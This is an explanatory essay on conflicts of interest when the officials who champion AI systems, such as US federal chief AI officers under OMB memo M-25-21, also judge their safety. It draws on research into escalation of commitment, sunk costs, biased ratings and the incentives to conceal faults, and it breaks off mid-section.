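# When an organization's AI champions also judge whether the system is safe

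## Who are an organization's AI champions, and how do they come to judge safety?

In many organizations, the people who bring in an artificial intelligence (AI) system also help decide whether it is safe. For example, a manager at a government lending agency might hear of a model that flags loans as possible fraud. She argues for it, finds the money, runs the trial and reports that it went well. Someone then has to accept the system's risks on the agency's behalf, and she signs the form because the loan program is hers. US federal policy, set by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), allows this. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a policy document known as M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies in two footnotes to let the officials "accountable for the mission outcome" of an AI system accept its risks.

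The manager is a champion, meaning a person or unit inside an organization that promotes an AI system and that others identify with its success. Her stake is anything she could gain or lose from the verdict, including money, reputation, credit, next year's budget and her belief in her own good judgment. Her review is an internal evaluation because the organization building or using the system runs it. An independent evaluation is done by people who have no stake in the verdict and who control their own methods and conclusions. An evaluator from outside the organization is not necessarily independent, since a consultant may depend on the same manager for the next contract.

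Management researchers described champions long before organizations had AI systems to promote. In a 1963 *Harvard Business Review* article on radical inventions, Donald Schon argued that a new idea in a large organization either finds a champion or dies. Ordinary support can't overcome indifference and resistance, so someone has to adopt the idea as a personal cause and risk their standing on it. Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins tested this description in 1990 by comparing 25 champions of new technology with 25 matched colleagues who had not championed anything. The champions took more risks, and they tried to influence others more often and in more varied ways. Both works reasonably treat champions as an asset. But a champion in Schon's sense has a personal stake in the idea by definition, and persisting against doubters does not obviously qualify someone to assess a system's safety.

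In 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told every agency to name a chief AI officer "to champion their agency's AI goals". A White House fact sheet from the same week, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An official can therefore be appointed as a champion, whatever he or she privately thinks of AI. Other federal offices also promote AI to their peers. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service hiring policy, argued in a memo to department heads that failure to adopt AI may be hurting the efficiency and quality of federal hiring. OPM's chief information officer wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

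### How promoting turns into judging

The roles of AI champion and safety judge can merge without anyone planning it. Engineers test a system as they build it to find out what to fix, so they already have results when someone asks whether it is fit for use. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that evaluation serves both purposes, measuring capabilities and risks and driving improvement.

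When an organization buys a system, the sponsor of the purchase is the obvious person to write the report on the pilot, because she knows the product and runs the office that tried it. She probably also chose that office, the length of the pilot, and what would count as success.

Organizations also ask users whether a tool is safe. Staff who use it every day have the most to say, while colleagues who gave up on it after a week have little to report. People who are affected by the tool but don't use it, such as a loan applicant the model flagged, aren't surveyed. AI developers face a similar problem when they survey their own employees about a new model.

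And sometimes an organization gives one office both jobs on purpose.

### The US chief AI officer

According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, at least 57 federal agencies had chief AI officers by July 2024 under President Biden's rules. It describes the officers as responsible both for compliance with AI policy and for championing their agency's AI strategy. This dual role therefore spans two administrations, though the 2025 memorandum emphasizes speed.

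Under M-25-21, the officer promotes AI adoption across the agency, advises its head, and gives guidance on AI investment and on preparing the workforce. The officer also sets up the process for deciding which uses are "high-impact". OMB defines these as uses in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Only high-impact uses must follow seven minimum practices, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for the people affected to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

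Under the memorandum, some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or detecting benefit fraud, are presumed to be high-impact. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing and notify the chief AI officer, who may reopen the question at any time. The officer can also certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, which then needs to follow the minimum practices only "where practicable". That exemption could apply to many uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 reported uses at 56 agencies, about double the year before. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found that most of the uses in the 2025 inventories were still in pilots or earlier stages.

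Finally, the officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground is a safety judgment, but the second requires an official whose job is to speed up adoption to decide how much delay is too much.

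OMB did attach checks to these waivers. The chief AI officer must consult other relevant officials, cannot delegate the decision, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the duty to report. Large agencies also need an AI governance board with members from the privacy and civil rights offices, although the chief AI officer is its vice-chair. Publication is probably the strongest of these checks, because it lets people outside the agency's AI program read the reasoning, while the reports go to OMB, which told agencies to speed up their use of AI.

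The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer wider power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a revised directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without telling lawmakers or the public and without a separate check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the reporting rules in M-25-21 should apply to any waiver of the seven minimum practices, but they don't cover waivers of the bans the department added itself. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects a competent officer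 could write a justification that explains away any conflict.

There is a serious case for having the same official champion an AI system and judge its safety. In the White House's (2025) announcement of the policy, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. A reviewer who answers only for risk can reject a system with little personal consequence, while the public suffers from the delay. An official who answers for the program knows how the system will work in practice and will face the consequences if it fails. The argument has merit, but it depends on the official actually facing those consequences.

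M-25-21 still applied in autumn 2026. OPM built its August memo on the high-impact category, and Homeland Security aligned parts of its new directive with the memorandum. In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) faulted the agency for falling short of OMB's AI requirements. President Trump did change the terminology that month, ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some still had not done so in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the new wording to official titles but kept existing legal language. So the officer's title may vary between agencies while the duties stay the same.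 Practice varies too, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in 2026 that the discretion M-25-21 leaves to agencies makes consistent implementation harder.

### Why safety is harder to judge than usefulness

A champion's claim that a tool saves time can be checked quickly, but evidence about safety takes longer to gather, and there is less of it. If the fraud model cuts the review of a loan from an hour to forty minutes, the office will know within a few dozen loans.

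Suppose the model makes a seriously harmful mistake in one case out of 1,000, and the pilot covers 500 cases. There is about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) that the pilot contains no such mistake and the manager can truthfully report a clean trial. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious mistake, and she would need to recognize a mistake when it happened. Once the agency runs the model on a million loans a year, the model would harm about 1,000 borrowers a year at the same rate.

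Mistakes are also hard to recognize because harm often shows up late. A borrower whom the model wrongly flags may spend months appealing before anyone establishes the error, and by then the pilot report is finished. A job applicant whom a screening tool ranks too low may never learn that a tool was involved.

The agency benefits from faster reviews, but the borrowers who are falsely accused are outside the organization. This weakens the case for letting the accountable official decide whether the system is safe. She notices a failure that slows the program but may not hear about one that harms people outside the agency. When her evidence has such gaps, her stake in the program can bias her judgment.

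### Bias, concealment and error

A champion's verdict can be wrong because of honest error, sincere bias or deliberate concealment. In an honest error, the evaluator reasons as well as a disinterested person would with the same evidence, but is mistaken. The manager with the clean pilot of 500 cases may be in this position. In sincere bias, the evaluator's stake shifts her judgment without her noticing. She reads doubtful cases generously, stops looking once the results are good, and believes what she signs. In deliberate concealment, the evaluator knows of a fault and leaves it out of the report, or words the report so that readers will miss it.

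A single verdict rarely shows whether an evaluator made an honest error, was biased, or concealed a problem. Honest errors should include both safe systems that fail review and unsafe ones that pass, whereas bias skews many verdicts in the same direction. Concealment leaves other evidence, such as a message or test result proving that the evaluator knew of the problem at the time.

The SBA case shows how little a disagreement can establish about motive. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left it out of its public inventory. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the inspector general believed the use was high-impact, but SBA managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better argument under the text of M-25-21, which lists fraud detection in government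 services as a presumed high-impact use. The managers may have had a stake in a lighter process, or they may equally have misread a definition that depends on the phrase "principal basis". The agency later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

OPM concluded in its August memo that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, provided an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. OPM also supplies federal hiring tools and is adding features to them, so it had an interest in the answer. Its reading has some support from OMB, which accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, but adds that human oversight does not by itself settle the matter. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Alder interviewed, welcomed the clearer guidance but thought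 a tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them would plainly have a large influence on who gets hired. An office with no stake might have reached the same conclusion as OPM, but outsiders cannot tell. That is a drawback of having an office judge tools it supplies, even when its judgment is right.

### Who is supposed to assess

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify and validate it. It calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. The stated reason is that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

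The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, discussed internal evaluation in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. The chapter NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that insiders have better access to the relevant material, that their methods were more mature than outside evaluators' at the time, and that pressure to publish may make them look less hard for faults. It still judges self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organizations "may be more forgiving" of themselves than outsiders would be. It wants auditors to check that each organization has an internal review by someone who has enough power to influence the outcome and was not directly involved in developing or operating the system. A companion chapter, NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*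 (2024), favors a mix of internal and independent evaluation and adds that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

OMB's M-25-21 is less strict. It requires an "independent reviewer within the agency who has not been involved in the development" to examine the impact assessment of a high-impact use. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who may sign anyway. If a vendor built the fraud model, nobody at the lending agency was involved in its development, so the manager's own deputy could do the review. The NIST and NTIA standards would disqualify the deputy if he uses the model or helps run it. But all of these norms define independence by who built or operated a system, so a senior official who spent two years arguing for the purchase but never worked on or used the software would still qualify as independent.

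## Do people judge a decision more kindly when it was their own?

An AI system's longtime backer may not be an independent reviewer if backing a decision affects how people judge it afterwards. Psychologists have tested for this effect since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how much more money they would put into a failing business project. People who had chosen the project often put in more than people who had inherited it, although several attempts to repeat the best-known experiment have failed or only partly succeeded. A few researchers also asked for ratings, which is closer to what a safety evaluator does. In two of their experiments, people who had made the original choice rated the same kind of evidence nearly half a point more favorably on a scale from 0 to 10. All of this work concerns business or personnel decisions, so we can only infer that it applies to AI safety.

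### Staw's investment task

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started this line of research. Staw had about 240 business students play the financial officer of a company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million for research and development, and wrote a short justification. The other half read that a different officer had already made the choice. Staw then showed everyone five years of results. Some students learned that the funded division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

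Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. In the other three groups, the previously funded division got between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Students gave the extra money only when they had made the first choice themselves and it had turned out badly. Staw's explanation was self-justification: people want to see their own past decisions as right, and investing again treats the first investment as sound. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or increasing support for a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Nobody can say what the correct sum would be, so the evidence of bias is the gap between people who made the first decision and people who did not.

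That gap does not always appear. Michał Białek and two colleagues (Economics and Business Review, 2021) translated Staw's task into Polish and analyzed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well, regardless of who had chosen them. The replication left out the written justification because Białek and colleagues thought that working through the material might have its own effect. An AI champion has usually written a justification, such as a business case or a pilot report, so Staw's version is closer to her position. But the omission is a weak defense of the original finding, since Staw's theory concerns responsibility for a decision rather than writing about it.

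Other replications have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in a marketing setting, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of Staw's study, lists one failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, reports partial support.

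Some of the better evidence for Staw's finding comes from experienced people. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) took 285 business people from executive MBA programs through three reviews of a hypothetical new product, giving everyone the same poor forecasts. Participants who were responsible for starting the project were generally more willing to continue it. Willingness fell from one review to the next as the bad news accumulated, but the gap between responsible participants and the others did not shrink. Reviewing an AI system at several stages may therefore not remove the champion's bias, if she has one.

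### Money already spent

A champion's organization has usually paid for the system before anyone judges it. That spending is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, and *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments on whether people do.

In one of them, students imagined that they were the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a competitor starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the money. Other students read that nothing had been spent yet and that an employee was proposing to build such a plane for $1 million, and only 10 of 60 agreed to it.

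Part of that difference may be sensible. In the unfinished project, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the comparison it buys a whole plane that is probably inferior. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the price of the proposed plane to $10 million. Again 10 of 60 students agreed, but they had to approve ten times as much new spending as the students with the unfinished plane, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the money already spent.

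In a follow-up more relevant to judging safety, Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Students with the unfinished project averaged 41, and students who had spent nothing averaged 34. So people with a sunk cost were more optimistic about the outcome as well as more willing to pay. The follow-up used the $1 million version of the proposal, so some of the seven-point difference may reflect a better plane. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to keep investing or resulted from their decision to do so.

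In their cleanest test, the ticket seller at a university theater gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, buyers who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, while those with either discount used about 3.3. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference was no longer significant over the last five plays.

It is less clear that the sunk cost has to be one's own. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's, 37 of 58 students (64 percent) still wanted to complete it, compared with 85 percent of those who imagined being the company's president. Of 61 students who imagined having bought two ski trips for the same weekend, 33 (54 percent) chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. Of 86 who imagined winning a choice of the same trips as a prize, 44 (51 percent) chose the $100 trip.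 Arkes and Blumer concluded that their evidence for an effect of personal involvement was equivocal. The prize version also undermines the original ski experiment, since students who had spent nothing chose the $100 trip nearly as often.

If other people's spending can have this effect, a reviewer from elsewhere in the lending agency may also be reluctant to write off a fraud model that the agency has paid for. Replacing the champion with such a reviewer would then remove only part of the bias.

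Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support a general sunk-cost effect. In 2012, Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending money or time. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, analyzed 98 effects from studies published between 1976 and 2013. They separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project, and found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. In decisions about use, the effect weakened with time, as it did at the theater.

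Roth and colleagues also found that the effect is particularly strong among students and young people, who make up most of the samples in this research, so laboratory results may overstate a senior official's bias. But familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably protect people. Arkes and Blumer had found the same when an economics professor gave the ski question to a class that had just studied sunk costs. About a third of the class chose the more expensive trip, much like students who had never taken economics, so telling champions about the bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

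The effect is not universal either. Roth and colleagues describe exceptions, including a large field experiment in Zambia in which households paid different prices for a water purifier and the price had no detectable effect on how much they used it. Players of a computerized treasure hunt mostly ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when they decided whether to keep digging there.

The sunk cost effect may be especially strong for AI systems. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang, 2009) pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. The IT and non-IT projects came from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the technology itself causes the difference. One plausible reason is that managers can see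 how much of a building is finished, but have to take someone's word for how far along a software project is.

### From spending to rating

A safety evaluator's job is to judge how good something is, and she is seldom asked to commit another $10 million to it. Research on personnel decisions is closer to that job, because managers routinely rate employees they chose themselves.

*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Sola, 2016) describes two early studies. In one, from 1982, Max Bazerman and colleagues asked participants to promote one of three fictitious candidates to store manager, then showed them figures suggesting that the new manager was doing poorly. A control group saw the same figures but read that a predecessor had made the promotion. Participants who had chosen the manager themselves recommended higher raises, rated the manager's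 potential more highly, and forecast better sales and profits than the control group did.

In a 1988 study, F. David Schoorman compared the ratings that supervisors in a large public sector organization gave three groups of employees on a standard appraisal form: those the supervisor had no part in hiring, those the supervisor had helped hire and wanted, and those hired over the supervisor's objection. Supervisors rated the employees they had wanted higher than those they had no part in hiring, and rated the employees they had opposed lower, though the second difference was smaller.

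Schoorman's study has the advantage of using real supervisors' ratings, but it had no outside measure of how well the employees worked. Its result could therefore have arisen without anyone defending a past decision. Supervisors may have been right about whom to hire, or an employee who impressed a supervisor at the interview may have kept impressing that supervisor for the same reasons.

Angelovski and colleagues added the missing comparison with outside experts. In their laboratory, a "manager" recommended one candidate for hiring and then had to work with both that candidate and one he or she had passed over. The employees answered questions about a short business case, and the manager and three experts graded the same answers. Compared with the experts, managers were biased in favor of the people they had hired or against the people they had rejected. When the experimenters gave managers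 a financial incentive, or had them do the employees' task first, the managers became stricter with everyone. The bias remained, but it shifted from generosity toward the hired to harshness toward the rejected.

Managers who did better at the task themselves were more biased, which Angelovski and colleagues attribute to overconfidence, so technical skill may not protect a champion from bias when reviewing an AI system. Fellow employees who had no part in the hiring also favored the person the manager had picked, giving more weight to the manager's choice than to their own assessment of the work. If the same happens in the lending agency, the manager's deputy could adopt her opinion of the fraud model even though he has no decision of his own to defend.

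The experiments in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) are the closest match to a safety review. German university students did a version of Staw's task in which they read expert reports between the bad news and the second investment. In some reports the experts argued for investing more in the struggling division, and in others they argued for pulling out. Students scored each report from 0 to 10 on its credibility, its relevance and its author's competence. The researchers compared these scores with those of neutral readers who had no investment decision to make. They averaged the differences into a number that is positive when a student favored the project, either by overrating the favorable reports or by underrating the unfavorable ones.

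| Experiment by Schultze and colleagues | Lean in ratings: chose the project | Lean in ratings: did not choose it | Reinvested: chose the project | Reinvested: did not choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 students, each picking four of eight reports | +0.40 | −0.01 | €11.48 million | €8.66 million |
| 204 students, each given two favorable and two unfavorable reports | +0.17 | −0.31 | €10.05 million | €7.74 million |

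The ratings differed by 0.41 points in one experiment and 0.48 in the other. Both differences are about 0.4 standard deviations, so a typical student who had chosen the project leaned further toward it than roughly 65 percent of those who had not. The ratings statistically accounted for around a third of the extra money.

This bias is modest, and the students could still tell good evidence from bad. In the larger experiment, some reports were deliberately weak and contradictory. Of the students who received both strong and weak reports, 85 percent rated the strong ones higher. Having chosen the project shifted ratings by a similar amount for both kinds of report. A champion with a bias this size would probably recognize a disastrous test result, but would be more likely to misjudge a borderline one, where half a point decides whether the system passes.

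The larger experiment also complicates the idea that uninvolved people are neutral. The students who had chosen the project were close to the neutral readers, while those who had not chosen it leaned against it. Schultze and colleagues suspect that their baseline was slightly off and that correcting it would reproduce the pattern of the smaller experiment. They may be right, but when a champion and a fresh reviewer disagree about a system, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is biased.

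Schultze and colleagues expected no bias in the search for information, and they found none. In three experiments, students who were responsible for the failing project asked for about as many unfavorable reports as the other students did. So a champion could commission a fair set of tests and then read the results too kindly. But balance was easy for the students because labels showed them in advance which side each report took, and someone who designs a safety test has no such list to choose from.

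### Rival explanations

Self-justification is only one possible reason for these results, and the alternatives have different consequences for who should judge an AI system.

Glen Whyte argued in 1986 that escalation comes from how people treat losses. He used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people count gains and losses from a reference point and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a project has lost $9 million, and spending another $1 million gives some chance of recovering all $10 million. On expected money alone, the bet is worth taking if that chance is above 10 percent.

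Suppose the pain of losing x million dollars is the square root of x. A manager who counts from the start of the project has a certain loss of $9 million if she stops, which feels like −3. If she continues and fails, she loses $10 million, which feels like about −3.16, and if she succeeds she is back at zero. She will therefore continue if the chance of success is above about 5 percent. A newcomer who counts from today stands to gain $9 million or lose $1 million by continuing. If gains follow the same curve, he will want a chance above 25 percent. So the two can disagree about whether to continue even when they accept all the same facts about the project.

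*Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov, 2009), a review of theories about failing information systems, points out that Whyte's account does not require personal responsibility for the original choice. That fits the students who wanted to finish another company's plane. The account can also explain why people who made the choice invest more, if they alone experience the bad results as a loss. It does not explain why they rate reports differently. A manager gambling to recover a loss could still report the risks accurately, but one who misreads the evidence cannot.

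Economists have a different objection, that persistence may be rational. A manager often knows more about a project than her superiors do, and stopping it can damage her reputation, so she may gain by continuing it when her employer would rather end it. Desai and Chulkov cite a 1993 laboratory experiment in which participants were more likely to continue a failing project when they believed they had private information about its prospects and that ending it would hurt their reputation.

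Persistence can also be good for the organization, because continuing a project provides more information about its value. If six more months of a pilot cost $1 million and there is a 20 percent chance of discovering that the system is worth $8 million, continuing has an expected gain of $600,000 even though the pilot will probably fail. Studies have found some degree of escalation in 30 to 40 percent of information system projects, and Desai and Chulkov find it hard to believe that so many are errors. That frequency is weak evidence, since mistakes can be common. But outsiders who see a manager continue after bad news can easily mistake patience for bias.

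The value of waiting is a reason to keep a pilot running but not to declare the system safe, because waiting is only worthwhile while the answer is unknown. The calculation also has to include harm during the wait, such as false accusations of fraud, even if the agency does not bear that harm. Private information could explain Schoorman's field results, since the supervisors may have known things about their employees that the appraisal form did not capture. It cannot explain the ratings that Schultze and colleagues collected, because they assigned responsibility at random and gave every student access to the same reports.

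Staw derived self-justification from cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. The theory holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often change the belief to remove the discomfort. One standard test has people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will change their minds more than those who were told to. David Vaidis and colleagues ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and published the results in 2024 as *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Opinions did differ between people who wrote such an essay and people who wrote a neutral one, but the feeling of choice, which the theory says is essential, made no significant difference.

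The escalation findings depend little on dissonance theory. Staw and later researchers measured investments and ratings directly, so the reliability of those findings depends on whether they replicate. Whyte's account doesn't need dissonance, and Arkes and Blumer wrote in 1985 that it added little to their understanding of sunk costs. They thought people keep going because stopping would feel like admitting waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* retested three later scenarios on that theme and reproduced the results of two. The 2024 result does weaken the claim that people judge their own choices kindly to relieve the discomfort of having been wrong.

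Schultze and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. People who chose an option almost always prefer it, and people examine information that conflicts with their preferences more closely, so they find more faults in it. This can happen without their noticing and without any threat to their self-image. If that is the main cause, whether an evaluator already favored the system matters more than who signed for it. The official who argued for the purchase for two years would be biased even if someone else had made the decision. A manager who had an AI system forced on her might judge it too harshly, as the supervisors in Schoorman's study may have judged the employees they had not wanted.

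## When does a champion gain by keeping quiet about a fault?

A champion who rates her own system too kindly may believe her report. Or she may know about a fault and leave it out because admitting it would damage her reputation. Whether she gains by keeping quiet depends on how much an admission would hurt her, how much worse it would be if someone else exposed the fault, and how likely that is. In a simple model with invented numbers, she gains by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is about three in four or higher. Loan officers at a bank in Argentina behaved much as this kind of model predicts. But in laboratory experiments, people's private judgments favored the side they had worked for, even when they earned money for accuracy.

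### Administrators who promised success

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished two kinds of officials who run public programs. "Trapped" administrators have promised in advance that a reform will work, so they can't risk an honest evaluation. "Experimental" administrators have argued only that the problem is serious, and have a second policy ready if the first fails. A bad result doesn't threaten them, because their job is to keep working on the problem.

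The manager at the lending agency could be either kind. If she told her superiors that this model would cut fraud, a bad result counts against her. If she told them that fraud was costing the agency too much and that she would try the model for a year, then try something else, she can report a fault and move on to the alternative.

Campbell thought most administrators wisely preferred evaluations whose outcomes they could control, since "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance". A trapped administrator does not have to hide a bad result if nobody produces one. Campbell's ironic advice to such administrators included relying on voluntary testimonials, preferably signed and handed directly to the person running the program. A champion whose office surveys its own users about an AI tool comes close to following that advice.

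An official can also announce an inflated result in good faith. Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut credited a crackdown on speeding with saving 40 lives, because traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956. But 1955 was a record year, and deaths tend to fall after a record year anyway. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good but that Ribicoff's figure overstated the evidence. He also praised the governor's integrity. A fraud-detection model bought after an unusually bad year for fraud would get undeserved credit in the same way.

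Frederick Fox and Barry Staw tested the idea of the trapped administrator in 1979. *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of a later review by Staw, describes the experiment. Business students played administrators whose jobs were either secure or insecure and whose policies met either severe or little resistance. After bad results, the students with both an insecure job and severe resistance were the most likely to commit more resources to the failing policy. Staw's review also covered a study in which people gave the highest ratings to administrators who stuck to one course and eventually succeeded, so administrators can benefit from looking consistent.

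Fox and Staw measured spending, as Staw had in 1976, so their result concerns persistence rather than concealment. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favorable to the idea that fear of failure drives escalation. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied a real organization and found no evidence that reducing the risk of project failure limits escalation, as it should if fear of failure were the main cause.

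### What an admission reveals

Economists can explain why a champion might keep quiet about a fault without assuming that anyone made a promise. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut argued in 1989 that a manager who privately knows her project is failing may continue it because dropping it would reveal that she chose badly and so may be less able than people thought.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modeled a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. She first exaggerates what she knows, and later becomes unwilling to change her investments when new information arrives. A champion who oversold an AI system in its first year could have the same reason to play down a warning in its second.

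An invented example shows how strong the incentive to keep quiet can be. Suppose half of all champions are skilled at choosing AI systems. Skilled champions choose a safe system 90 percent of the time, and the others 50 percent of the time. Superiors cannot observe skill directly, and a champion's career depends on how likely they think she is to be skilled. Before any report, they put that probability at 50 percent.

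Suppose 100 of 200 champions are skilled. The skilled champions choose 90 safe systems and 10 faulty ones, and the others choose 50 of each. Of the 60 champions with faulty systems, only 10 are skilled, so when a champion admits a fault, her superiors should lower their belief that she is skilled from 0.5 to 10/60, or about 0.17. Of the 140 champions with safe systems, 90 are skilled, so a report of "safe" raises that belief to 90/140, or about 0.64, if her superiors trust the report.

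Now suppose a champion discovers a fault that nobody else knows about. If she admits it, she ends up at 0.17. If she reports "safe" and nobody finds out, she ends up at 0.64. If someone does find out, assume that her superiors give up on her completely and their belief falls to zero. Writing p for the chance of exposure, silence pays when

(90/140) × (1 − p) > 10/60,

which holds whenever p is below about 74 percent.

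If a champion's superiors know that champions reason this way, they expect everyone to report "safe" and learn nothing from the report alone. They still learn something when no fault comes to light. Suppose the chance of exposure is 72 percent. About 43 of the 60 faulty systems are then exposed, leaving 17 hidden, about 3 of which belong to skilled champions. The superiors see 157 champions with clean records, of whom 93 are skilled, so a clean record is worth about 0.59. A champion who keeps quiet about a fault has a 28 percent chance of a clean record, so keeping quiet is worth 0.28 × 0.59, or about 0.17, the same as admitting the fault. The break-even chance of exposure has fallen only from 74 to 72 percent, so suspicious superiors do little to discourage concealment unless they also look for faults.

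The result depends heavily on how much worse exposure is than admission. In the example, admitting the fault already destroys most of the champion's reputation, so she has little more to lose from exposure. Suppose she would also lose her job if exposed, and that this is as bad for her as a fall to −1 on the same scale. She then gains by keeping quiet only if the chance of exposure is below 29 percent.

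Whether a champion gains by keeping quiet also depends on how strongly a fault indicates a lack of skill. If the less skilled champions chose safe systems 80 percent of the time instead of 50, admitting a fault would lower the belief that the champion is skilled only to 0.33, and the break-even chance of exposure would fall to 37 percent. If skill made no difference to the choice, an admission would not lower that belief at all, and any chance of exposure would be reason enough to admit the fault. Campbell's experimental administrator is in roughly this position, because she never claimed to know which policy would work.

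The example leaves out conscience, the law and any concern for borrowers, all of which make real champions more honest. It also assumes that superiors draw only one conclusion from an admission. They might reasonably think that a champion who found a subtle fault in her own system was careful. Admitting it would then hurt her less than it does in the example.

But the chance of exposure may be far below 74 percent for many safety faults. Harm often comes to light late, and the champion may have a different job by then. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer studied managers who learn about a project's quality through bad news, as a bank does when a borrower defaults. They found that the distortions from career concerns tend to grow with the project's expected quality. Evidence about safety often arrives as bad news too, such as accidents and complaints. If the result carries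 over, champions of the most promising systems may have the strongest reason to wait before admitting a problem.

### Loan officers who rated their own borrowers

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a setting that closely resembles the model. Loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina recommended how much to lend to the businesses they managed. They also rated each business's risk every month, so a bad rating reflected on their own work. The bank recommended moving each business to a new officer after three years, so officers could predict when a successor was likely to check their ratings.

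During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same businesses and worse at predicting default. Both trends reversed in the third year. At the end of the second year, businesses with the best rating and those one grade below defaulted equally often, after the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, the gap in default rates between the two grades was 28 percentage points.

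The change also appeared among officers who ended up keeping the business, so expecting a successor was enough to cause it. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history, showed no such pattern, so the businesses themselves were probably not changing in the third year.

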